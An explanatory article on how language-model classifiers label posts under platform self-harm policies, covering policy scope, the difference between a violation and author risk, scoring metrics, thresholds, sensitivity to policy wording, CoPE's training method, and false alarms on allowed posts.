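# AI-Generated Labels for Self-Harm Policies: What Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Classifiers Catch and Miss

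## What a self-harm policy label is

A self-harm policy label is a decision about whether a text falls under a written rule about suicide and self-harm, or under one level of such a rule. Social networks, video sites and chatbot companies write these rules. For a long time, they were usually applied by manual review, in which a moderator, clinician or annotator read each item and decided. A language model can now make the same kind of decision. A company puts its policy in the model's instructions, adds a post, and gets back an answer such as "breaks the rule" or "does not". How much human review these answers can replace depends partly on how often they are right and partly on which question they address. People confuse at least three such questions.

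### What the rules cover

Platforms are strictest about encouragement and instructions. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, bans content that promotes, encourages, coordinates or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury. The ban on encouragement also covers memes and fiction. X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (2026) lists some less obvious violations: asking strangers for encouragement, looking for partners in a group suicide, telling people their injuries are not severe enough, and discouraging someone from seeking help.

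Rules on depictions of self-harm depend more on context. Meta removes graphic depictions of self-injury regardless of the surrounding text, but puts older, healed injuries behind a warning screen and shows them only to adults. X allows healed scars in a post about recovery and removes most other images of self-harm.

Platforms mostly leave up posts in which people disclose that they are suicidal or have hurt themselves. Meta offers these users resources and hides the post from under-18s, while X offers hotlines and takes no action against the post. Both companies say people need somewhere to talk and find support. On expert advice, Meta also leaves a live video running while someone talks about attempting suicide, so that friends and relatives have time to call for help. It cuts the stream when the threat becomes an attempt.

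The policies also make exceptions. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* allows educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, as well as content in the public interest, such as a parliamentary debate. X exempts research, advocacy and prevention work. News reporting usually qualifies under one of these exceptions, and recovery stories under a separate one.

Two features of these policies make labelling difficult for both people and machines. First, there are usually more than two possible outcomes. YouTube may allow a video, restrict it by age, add a panel of crisis resources or remove it. Meta removes mockery of a known survivor but restricts mockery of suicide as a concept to adults. Second, the text sometimes lacks the deciding fact. Meta may remove a suicide note once it has confirmed a suicide or an attempt through family, police or the press, which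 a labeller cannot do from the note alone.

Policies also differ in scope. The platform X counts dangerous stunts and substance abuse as self-harm. *Suicide and Self-Harm*, a Stanford lecture on platform safety (Stamos, 2026), lists substance abuse among the subjects that such policies usually leave out. So there is no single "self-harm" label that a model could learn and apply to every platform.

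### Topic, violation and author risk

In one paraphrased post, the writer has wished for weeks to fall asleep and not wake up, has told no one, and asks whether other people have felt like this and what helped.

The post is about suicide or self-harm, but it does not break X's or Meta's policies. It is a disclosure and a request for support, and both companies would leave it up and offer help. Its author may be at risk, but the post alone is not enough to tell. The wish to fall asleep and not wake up is very close to the first item on a screening form for primary care, the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. A clinician using that form would then ask whether the person has had actual thoughts of killing themselves.

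Suppose someone replies and urges the writer to go through with it. The reply is on the topic and plainly breaks the rule, but it contains no sign that the person replying is suicidal.

Even a carefully drafted policy can easily blur the difference between content about self-harm and content that breaks the rules. X's definition of self-harm includes "expressing desire or intent" to do it, but its list of what it removes does not, and it lists personal disclosures of suicidal thoughts as allowed. A model given only the definition would have good grounds to flag the post above, but should let it pass if given the whole policy.

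Confusing a violation with author risk does more damage, because a violation calls for taking content down and author risk calls for reaching a person. Researchers draw a similar distinction between author risk and content harm, which is what a text may do to its readers. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, pointed out that earlier work had mostly tried to predict the suicide risk of a post's writer and had ignored its readers. They instead graded Korean posts on five levels: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated to suicide. This scheme keeps legality, harm and topic apart. In their design, a moderator checks everything in the top three levels. Illegal content then goes to the police and the host site, harmful content to the host site only, and potentially harmful content to the host site or nowhere.

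Much of the difficulty is in that middle level. Park and colleagues put quotations about suicide, vivid personal accounts and memorial pages in this grey area because the same text may comfort one reader and trigger another. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (Park, Baik and colleagues, 2026), the later journal article on the benchmark, keeps the five levels and the focus on readers.

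Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, studied author risk rather than content harm. They had a psychiatrist rate 516 posts from a Reddit crisis forum by the severity of what each author expressed. They warned that content harm and author risk are "not interchangeable constructs", although researchers call both "suicide content detection", and they said their own labels do not measure suicide risk. The psychiatrist saw one post at a time, with no interview, no history and no knowledge of what happened afterwards. An author-risk label on a text is therefore a judgement of how severe the text sounds to an expert. It is useful for deciding who needs a response first, but it is not a diagnosis. In a 2021 update to Davis's *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (2019), Meta similarly says that its algorithms look for potential suicide and self-injury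 content and are not intended to diagnose anyone.

The distinction also matters legally. Krishnan and colleagues report that a California law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to measure users' suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A label that only separates permitted from forbidden content does not measure suicidal ideation.

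### The clinical vocabulary

Clinicians divide suicidal thoughts into passive ideation, a wish to be dead or not to exist, and active ideation, thoughts of ending one's own life. *Predicting Next-Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At-Risk Youth* uses the terms this way. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intent to die, which distinguishes it from a suicide attempt. *Developmental predictors of suicide attempts from childhood to early adulthood*, a 15-year cohort study, relied on trained interviewers to establish intent.

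The standard instrument is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner et al., 2011) describes five levels of suicidal ideation: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. A separate part records behaviour, including preparation, interrupted and actual attempts, and non-suicidal self-injury. Raters can draw on an interview, family accounts and medical records, none of which are available to a moderator looking at one post.

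Professionals do not always mean the same thing by "active" suicidal ideation. *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage* reports interviews with primary-care staff about how they assess young people. Some tied the term to having a plan, some to how recent the thoughts were, and some to thoughts of killing oneself rather than thoughts of death. A policy that uses the term without defining it leaves the model with the same ambiguity.

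### How software produces a label

A moderation endpoint is a vendor's ready-made service that scores text against fixed harm categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation lists three for self-harm. "Self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. "Self-harm/intent" covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to. "Self-harm/instructions" covers advice on how to self-harm, along with encouragement to do it. For each category, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1. The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a severe case. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. This advice is important for self-harm because the intent category, by definition, includes disclosures that X and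 Meta leave up.

A prompted classifier is a general language model whose prompt instructs it to apply a given policy. The customer supplies the categories and can change a rule by editing the policy document. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the policy but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt also includes a small number of labelled examples, such as the post about not waking up, labelled "allowed, offer resources". Neither method involves retraining the model.

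These tools are recent. Early restrictions relied on word lists. In 2012 Instagram blocked searches on 17 hashtags linked to eating disorders, and Tumblr and Pinterest took similar steps. Stamos judges these measures "mostly ineffective" because users respelled the tags, in some cases in around a hundred ways. Next came classifiers that developers trained on labelled data. Facebook added screening algorithms in 2017, and *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced OpenAI's moderation endpoint in August 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical account and defined self-harm content as a graphic description of self-harm or a show of support for it. Such content appeared in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so the team used an older model, GPT-3, to write artificial examples for the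 initial training. Changing the definition in such a system requires new training labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed having the model work from a written policy instead. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then study the disagreements, clarify the wording and repeat the process. OpenAI said this cut a policy revision from months to hours, but that people would still have to check the output for bias.

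GPT-4 is now several generations old, and OpenAI has replaced the 2022 classifier with one built on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text, presented in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The 2023 proposal has become ordinary practice, both with general models and with models trained specifically to follow whatever policy they receive. Large platforms tend to combine methods. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so small, fast classifiers do most of the screening and language models handle the ambiguous cases.

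### How to score a label

To test a labeller, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the human judgements that they treat as correct. Suppose that reviewers and a model both label the same 200 posts, with these invented counts:

| | Reviewers: breaks the rule | Reviewers: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

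Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are true cases (40 of 60, or 0.67). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag (130 of 150, or 0.87). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a model that flags everything or almost nothing cannot have a high F1.

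Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds violations. The model above is right on 170 of 200 posts, or 85%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 75% while missing every true case. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators. Violations were so rare that agreement could be high even if annotators mislabeled all of them, so they switched to F1 on samples deliberately chosen to include many likely violations. True cases are also overrepresented in the invented table, where the prevalence (the share of all posts that are true cases) is 25%, far above the 0.04% in OpenAI's traffic.

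When there are several classes, researchers often report macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class with equal weight. In the table, the F1 for posts that do not break the rule is 0.90, so macro F1 is 0.81. Because of the equal weighting, poor performance on a small class lowers macro F1 as much as poor performance on a large one, and small classes can matter a great deal in this field.

Macro F1 treats all mistakes between classes alike, which suits a severity scale badly. Confusing passive ideation with a recent attempt is worse than missing by one step. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes account of the distance:

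κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of posts that the reviewer put at level i and the model at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each had used the levels as often as they did, but independently of the other. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

All of these figures depend on the question the reviewers answered. If a model flags the post about not waking up, the flag is a false alarm under X's rule and lowers precision. But if the reference labels mark passive ideation, the same flag is a correct detection and raises recall.

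## How a written policy becomes a label

A prompted classifier works from three pieces of text: an instruction, a policy and the content under review. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the procedure they use at Meta. They join the three texts into one prompt, and the model returns a probability for each label that the policy permits:

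P(label | instruction, policy, content)

The bar means "given". The policy's wording is one of the inputs, so rewording a rule can change the probability even if the rule's meaning stays the same.

### From probability to decision

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the model is instructed to answer only "1" for a violation or "0" for anything else. Software can then read the probabilities of those two tokens, ignore the rest, and rescale the two so they sum to 1. If the model gives 0.54 to "1" and 0.06 to "0", the rescaled probability of a violation is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90.

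A threshold, τ, turns this number into a decision. The system flags the post if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

Liu and colleagues choose τ on a validation set, a separate batch of labelled posts, so as to reach a target for precision or recall or to reflect what each kind of error costs. Suppose that the invented table of 200 posts above, 50 of which break the rule, came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results, also invented:

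| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 50) | Other posts flagged (of 150) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Raising the threshold never adds flagged posts, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, but not always. A platform that sends every flagged post to a moderator might accept a threshold of 0.3, while one that removes posts automatically would want a threshold closer to 0.8.

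The score reflects confidence, not severity, so a company that wants to allow mild breaches has to rewrite its policy instead of raising the threshold.

*NodeSyn* (2026) tested a guard model, which screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs, using a single sentence of policy from the model's own documentation. Content counted as harmful if the model gave it a probability above 0.6. The sentence forbids a chatbot from generating content that harms the user or others, such as instructions for suicide. *NodeSyn* considered this a perfect match for self-harm. The sentence does cover instructions, but it gives no guidance on how to label a disclosure, a memorial page or a recovery story.

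A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Kath and colleagues describe research in which two older instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too little abusive text, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much. Each model kept its own tendency across several datasets and prompts. An operator who changes models therefore has to recalibrate.

Reasoning models write out an argument before they answer, so the probability of the label depends on the argument as well as the prompt. Before the model reaches the label, it has often already stated the answer in its argument. Liu and colleagues found that the scores bunch near 0 and 1. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 then changes few decisions, and the operator loses most of the control shown in the table. They address this by running the model several times on the same post and averaging the scores. If seven of ten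 arguments end in a confident "violation" and three in a confident "no violation", the post gets about 0.7. Ten runs cost roughly ten times as much as one.

### Fixed categories and supplied policies

With a moderation endpoint, the customer can choose the threshold but not the policy, because the vendor built the categories in during training. The policy is also built into several models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company wrote with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, calls such models "prebaked" and counts Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma among them. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announced a small classifier with a narrower purpose, which is to stop chatbots from encouraging or directing youth suicide. The classifier runs on an ordinary computer processor at very low cost, but a developer would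 have to retrain it to enforce a different rule.

Other models take the policy as input, and a few are built specifically for this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model released in October 2025 in two sizes, labels text under whatever policy the customer supplies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a much smaller model of the same name from the company Zentropi. The model reads a policy and a text and returns a single token, 0 or 1.

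Fixed-category models apply a written policy poorly even when it is included in the prompt. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and compared several models with their labels. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, a Llama Guard model reached an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Its safety training seems to have taught it one set of rules at the expense of its ability to follow others. Developers of newer guard models have started to test this ability. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for instance, reports tests on custom policies alongside the usual harm benchmarks.

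OpenAI concedes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. For self-harm, OpenAI uses both kinds of system. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers first pick out anything related to self-harm, and an internal policy-reading model called Safety Reasoner then checks that material against a detailed taxonomy. The first stage needs very high recall because Safety Reasoner never receives what the small classifiers miss. If they flag 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner catches 93% of those, the whole system catches about 88%.

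### Writing a policy that a model can apply

Chakrabarti and colleagues gave every policy the same format: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and examples of borderline cases. OpenAI's guide recommends much the same, with an instruction at the top that fixes the form of the answer. It also asks for rules of precedence and a route for unclear cases. A short policy along these lines, invented but close to the rules of X and Meta, might read:

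| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself or ending one's own life. |
| Violates (1) | Text that urges someone to self-harm, tells people their injuries are not severe enough, looks for partners in a group suicide, or gives instructions. |
| Does not violate (0) | A person's account of their own suicidal thoughts or past self-harm; a request for support; a recovery story; news, research or prevention. |
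| Borderline examples | A writer wishes not to wake up and asks what helped others: 0. A reply urges that writer to go through with it: 1. |
| Precedence and default | If a text contains both permitted and prohibited material, answer 1. If no listed violation applies, answer 0. |

This definition leaves out "expressing desire or intent", a phrase in X's definition of self-harm that is hard to reconcile with its tolerance of disclosures. An experienced moderator learns which of two conflicting passages the company means, but a model has only the text and may resolve the conflict differently from one post to the next.

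The default matters most for posts that no line of the policy covers, such as a bleak song lyric posted without comment. Under this policy, the lyric stays up. A more cautious platform could send such posts to manual review, as OpenAI's guide advises for ambiguous cases. The guide also advises against using "generally" and "usually", since these words imply exceptions without listing them.

Some rules cannot take this form. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded any criterion that requires outside information, including whether a claim is true and what an author privately intends. A self-harm policy can therefore cover a stated wish to die, but not whether the writer means it. Nor can it cover Meta's rule on confirmed suicide notes, because confirming a note requires outside information. More context helps with some of these cases. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper has room for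 the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

Advice about length is less settled. OpenAI's early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best for gpt-oss-safeguard, though the model gave reasonable results at around 10,000. Platform policies are far longer. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's content policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's, across all types of harm. Yet adding more policy text helped when they tested models on Bluesky's labels. They started with short descriptions of the labels, then added the principles behind the rules, the detailed scope and exceptions for each label, or both. Bluesky's instructions to its moderators are not public, so they took the details from the rules of Hive, the vendor that automates several of Bluesky's labels, including self-harm. Adding the details roughly halved the share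 of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The two findings may be compatible. The details mostly added scope and exceptions, and a model without them tends to flag anything on the topic. OpenAI saw small but meaningful losses in accuracy when it put several policies into one prompt. Together, the findings suggest that a self-harm prompt should contain every self-harm exception and leave out the rules on spam. But the two teams tested different models, and nobody has run this comparison on self-harm posts alone.

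### A worked example: a policy for teenagers

Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes a real policy of this kind. Vys, which works on child safety, wrote it with Zentropi for platforms with users aged 13 to 17. It sorts content into four zones, each with its own action:

| Zone | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Removes the content |
| 2 | Keeps it behind a warning and out of feeds, search results and recommendations |
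| 3 | Keeps it without a warning, but out of feeds, search results and recommendations |
| 4 | Keeps it and may recommend it as normal |

The middle zones exist because Vys feared that removing content outright would discourage teenagers from seeking help and cut them off from accounts of recovery. Vys cites research on the "Papageno effect", the protective influence of stories about hope and recovery.

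The policy has two versions, one for ages 13 to 15 and one for ages 13 to 17, and the same post can get a different label under each. The post about wishing not to wake up expresses passive ideation. The 13-to-15 version puts it in Zone 2, behind a warning, and the 13-to-17 version puts it in Zone 3. If the writer had instead expressed active ideation by speaking of killing themselves, the 13-to-15 version would remove the post and the 13-to-17 version would put it in Zone 2. Vys calls this a jump of two zones, although the zone numbers it gives are one apart. Education about suicide that follows safe-messaging guidance is in Zone 4 in both versions.

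Vys decided each category separately, so neither version is a uniformly stricter copy of the other. The version for the younger group adds a category for replies from teenagers who try to counsel someone in an active crisis. It removes these replies because, according to Vys, children of that age lack the emotional regulation and clinical knowledge to handle a crisis. Vys acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete, particularly on whether the Papageno effect holds for younger adolescents, and says it accepted more over-removal in order to be cautious.

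These choices are contestable. X and Meta leave disclosures of suicidal thoughts up, though Meta hides them from minors, so a 14-year-old's disclosure could stay on those platforms but disappear under Vys's younger version. None of the four zones involves contacting the writer or offering help, so a platform using the policy would need a separate author-risk label for that, especially for posts it removes. It would also need to know the user's age before choosing a version, and the age may not be clear from the post.

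To test a model against the policy, Vys had people label more than 1,100 items under both versions, deliberately including extra Zone 1 material. If 1% of a platform's content belonged in Zone 1, a random sample of 1,100 would contain about 11 Zone 1 items, and a single miss would lower recall by nine percentage points. Oversampling gives a steadier estimate of recall, but it also makes precision higher than it would be on ordinary traffic.

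A model that outputs only 0 or 1, as CoPE does, cannot return a zone directly. One solution is to check each post against Zone 1, then Zone 2, then Zone 3, and put whatever matches none of them in Zone 4. A post that fits several zones then gets the first one it matches, and a false positive for Zone 1 removes the post before the milder options are considered. Vys devotes a second article to putting the policy into operation. The first article gives no accuracy figures, so it is evidence about how to design a policy but doesn't show how well a model applies one.

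### When rewording changes the label

Two policies with the same meaning ought to produce the same labels. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether they do. Its models judged records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy. These records are quite unlike social media posts, but the mechanism is the same. The researchers changed the policy's sentence structure, swapped in synonyms such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", or moved exceptions from the individual rules into a section at the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

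Models sometimes change their answer even when they get an identical prompt twice. Weng and colleagues measured this background rate and subtracted it:

excess flips = P(verdict changes after a rewrite) − P(verdict changes on a rerun)

Researchers tested four small, inexpensive models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Rewriting the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four models. The verdicts certainly depended on the policy's content, because replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of them, almost all from unsafe to safe. In the larger GPT-5.6-sol, rewrites changed no more verdicts than the background rate, but 31% of the changes were in clear-cut cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same.

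The result about exceptions is the worrying one for self-harm policies, because they allow disclosure, recovery, news and prevention content through exceptions. Tidying a policy's layout could change which of these a small model flags.

Swapping the letters that stand for "flag" and "do not flag" can change a classifier's error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested this on XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate was 97% with the original prompt, 33% after the swap, and 49% after a paraphrase of the instruction. On an ethics benchmark, the swap lowered Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B's results changed much less. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but an operator can't assume that a threshold still holds after even a cosmetic edit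 to the prompt.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a more radical answer, a system that stores past cases with their labels and compares each new post with them. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and no language model reads a policy at that point. Staff change the policy by relabelling stored cases. This makes decisions independent of the policy's wording, but a post unlike any earlier case has no precedent, and a broad policy change could require relabelling many cases.

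### How CoPE learned to follow the text

Chakrabarti and colleagues turned sensitivity to wording into a tool for finding vague passages. They call the method Binocular Labeling, and it goes as follows:

1. The team writes a policy. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and the team tidies the result.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both wordings.
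3. The team sets aside every text with matching labels and reviews only the mismatches, keeping whichever label is more faithful to the policy.
4. The team revises the policy to clear up what caused the mismatches, and begins again with a fresh rewrite.

The cycle ends when the F1 between the two sets of labels passes 0.9. People then correct the labels one last time.

The method saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to read the easy cases, but some labels can still depend on the policy's wording. If each version flags 100 texts and F1 is exactly 0.9, they share 90 and each flags 10 that the other doesn't, so the wording decides the label for 20 texts. A more serious problem is that matching labels can still be wrong. Both sets come from the same GPT-4 tool, so if it misreads a dark joke under both wordings, the labels match and no one checks the text. The paper also describes the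 0.9 standard as agreement among human raters, but its procedure measures agreement between two sets of machine labels.

A model can do well on a moderation test without reading the policy, by flagging whatever usually counts as harmful. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that even leading models tend to label in line with their own safety training. The second part of the method, Contradictory Example Training, is designed to make this strategy fail by training the model on policies that disagree. For each type of harm, the CoPE team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five versions of each policy by deleting a definition or subcategory, for a total of roughly 15 to 25 policies.

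The same text appears in the training data many times, with different correct answers depending on the policy. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts might violate a policy that bans all mention of suicide but be allowed under one that bans only encouragement. The model can label both cases correctly only by using the policy. The team trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

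They tested it on texts and policy variants that they had held back from training. The self-harm results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 83% | 93% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69% | 89% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65% | 84% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 96% | 70% |

On this test, CoPE and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, each missed about 7 in 100 violations, and about one in six of their flags was wrong. Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size to CoPE, missed the fewest violations, but 44% of its flags were wrong. CoPE's training therefore made a large difference for a small model, and its advantage over GPT-4o on self-harm is speed and cost. On harassment, CoPE also found far more violations, 78% compared with GPT-4o's 17%.

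The comparison favours CoPE in some respects. Its makers built the test set, wrote the policies in the format they had trained it on, and used only English. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard were tested only on the policies that roughly matched their own categories, so their results may not cover quite the same material. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the reference labels began as the output of a GPT-4 tool. Chakrabarti and colleagues used outside data for hate speech, where CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%, but they found no third-party self-harm dataset with published labelling guidelines.

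### Results for newer models

OpenAI has not published an equivalent self-harm table for gpt-oss-safeguard. The self-harm scores in its technical report measure how safely the models reply when used as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. The report's main labelling test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model managed this on 46.3% of texts, GPT-5-thinking on 43.2%, and the general model from which gpt-oss-safeguard was made on 32.5%. Under this scoring, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 59%. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%, about three points above GPT-5-thinking.

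In one test, *BELLS-O* (2026) measured the share of harmful chatbot exchanges that each system detected, using 100 exchanges per category of harm. In the column headed "SH", apparently self-harm, the general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.4% and Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, 91%. OpenAI's fixed-category endpoint detected 87.4%, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 86.5%, and GPT-5.2 only 66.6%. So a newer and more capable general model is not necessarily better at this task, and reading a policy did not give gpt-oss-safeguard an edge over the endpoint. But these detection rates measure only recall, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. GPT-5.2's lower rate may reflect a higher threshold for classifying content as harmful. The top two systems' rates are also too close to rank them with only 100 exchanges per category.

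Majumdar and colleagues tested more recent models and measured both kinds of error, but only across all of Bluesky's categories combined. On the random posts, with the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, while GPT-5.6 had 0.31 and 0.58. Bluesky's own system was right every time it flagged one of these posts, but it found only 12% of the violations. The models had much higher recall, but only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, broke a rule, which is too few to assess performance on self-harm separately.

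## Content wrongly flagged

When Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on random Bluesky posts, about seven in ten of its flags were wrong, across all types of harm. With self-harm, much of the risk of wrong flags falls on posts that use suicide-related words for a purpose the policy allows.

### Why models flag allowed text

X and Meta would probably leave up all of these invented examples:

| Kind of text | Example | Why it is not a violation |
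|---|---|---|
| Joke or hyperbole | "Double maths on a Monday, just kill me." | The writer doesn't mean it. |
| Concern for a friend | "She says she wants to die and I don't know who to tell." | The writer wants help for someone else. |
| Reassurance | "I'm safe tonight, I promise." | The writer is denying a present danger. |
| Past experience | "I tried to end my life when I was 19." | The writer is disclosing something that is over. |
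| Quotation | "A stranger told my brother to kill himself. Who does that?" | The writer is condemning someone else's words. |
| Fiction | "In the last chapter the captain takes his own life." | Nobody real is at risk, and the text doesn't promote the act. |
| Therapy talk | "When the thoughts of dying come, what do you do next?" | A counsellor is asking in order to help. |
| Recovery or prevention | "Three years today since I last hurt myself." | The writer is marking progress. |

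Most of these contain the same key words as a real violation or emergency, and the quotation repeats the abuse almost word for word. The correct label depends on who is speaking, whom they mean, when it happened and whether they are serious, and a short post often leaves some of that out. Real posts are also less clear-cut than those in the table. A story that encourages suicide still breaks Meta's rule, and people sometimes mean what they say as a joke.

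A model that can only answer "violates" or "does not violate" has no obvious label for a despairing post from an exhausted student. One possible remedy is to give harmless readings their own labels, as *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) does in a benchmark of indirect expressions of distress, most of them from Singaporean sources. Its "benign" label covers everyday behaviour and figures of speech, such as complaining that work is killing you. Its "distress" label covers sadness, burnout or hopelessness with no sign of self-harm or a wish to die.

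A classifier's false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless texts it is tested on. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a crisis filter made by Verily, the health company where most of them work, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-based moderation endpoint. The first test included 900 harmless messages that language models wrote about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. OpenAI's endpoint flagged one of them, a specificity of 0.999. The second test used human-written messages about mental health, which two clinicians had relabelled. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 40 of the 400 messages that the clinicians considered harmless, a specificity of 0.899. The specificity of Verily's filter fell from 0.992 in the first test to 0.859 in the second.

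The two sets differ in authorship as well as topic, and the clinicians labelled crises rather than policy violations. Still, the first test measured little more than whether a classifier can tell a suicidal message from a question about insurance. Topic doesn't explain every false alarm. An NVIDIA guard model built on Llama 3.1 flagged 220 of the 900 routine health messages and did better on the mental-health ones.

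### Teenagers' everyday messages

The most detailed evidence on self-harm comes from what teenagers type on their own phones. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used an app that records keyboard input, including private messages, web searches and notes, with the consent of the teenagers or their parents. The participants were 13 to 18 years old and came from two groups at elevated risk of suicide.

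Staff read 171,468 entries from 22 participants and marked 749 (0.44%) as suicide-related. Two people coded each entry and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, with a condensed version of the coding manual and eight labelled examples. They also tested a word list they had built for teenagers' language.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Wrong flags (approximate) |
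|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, few-shot | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1,150 |
| Purpose-built word list | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 490 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Each method found about 644 of the 749 entries, and at a precision of 0.36, the model must have flagged about 1,790 entries in total. It therefore raised more than twice as many false alarms as the word list for the same number of hits. Precision was low partly because true cases were rare, but that affected both methods equally.

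The staff counted jokes about suicide as suicide-related, so the model was correct to flag them in this test. Its false alarms were on text that was not about suicide, and Bloom and colleagues mention general talk about death as one source of confusion. They had also tried zero-shot prompts on a few entries, but dropped the prompts because they did not separate suicide from wider mental-health topics such as depression and anxiety.

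The word list had some advantages over the model. The team had refined it on 12,000 other entries from one of the same groups of teenagers, adding slang and replacing ambiguous single words with longer phrases. The model had eight examples and no further training. Bloom and colleagues say that a different model or prompt might have done better, and GPT-4o mini was already old when they published. Their result is a warning about using a cheap general model with a short prompt for this job, but it doesn't measure what current models can do.

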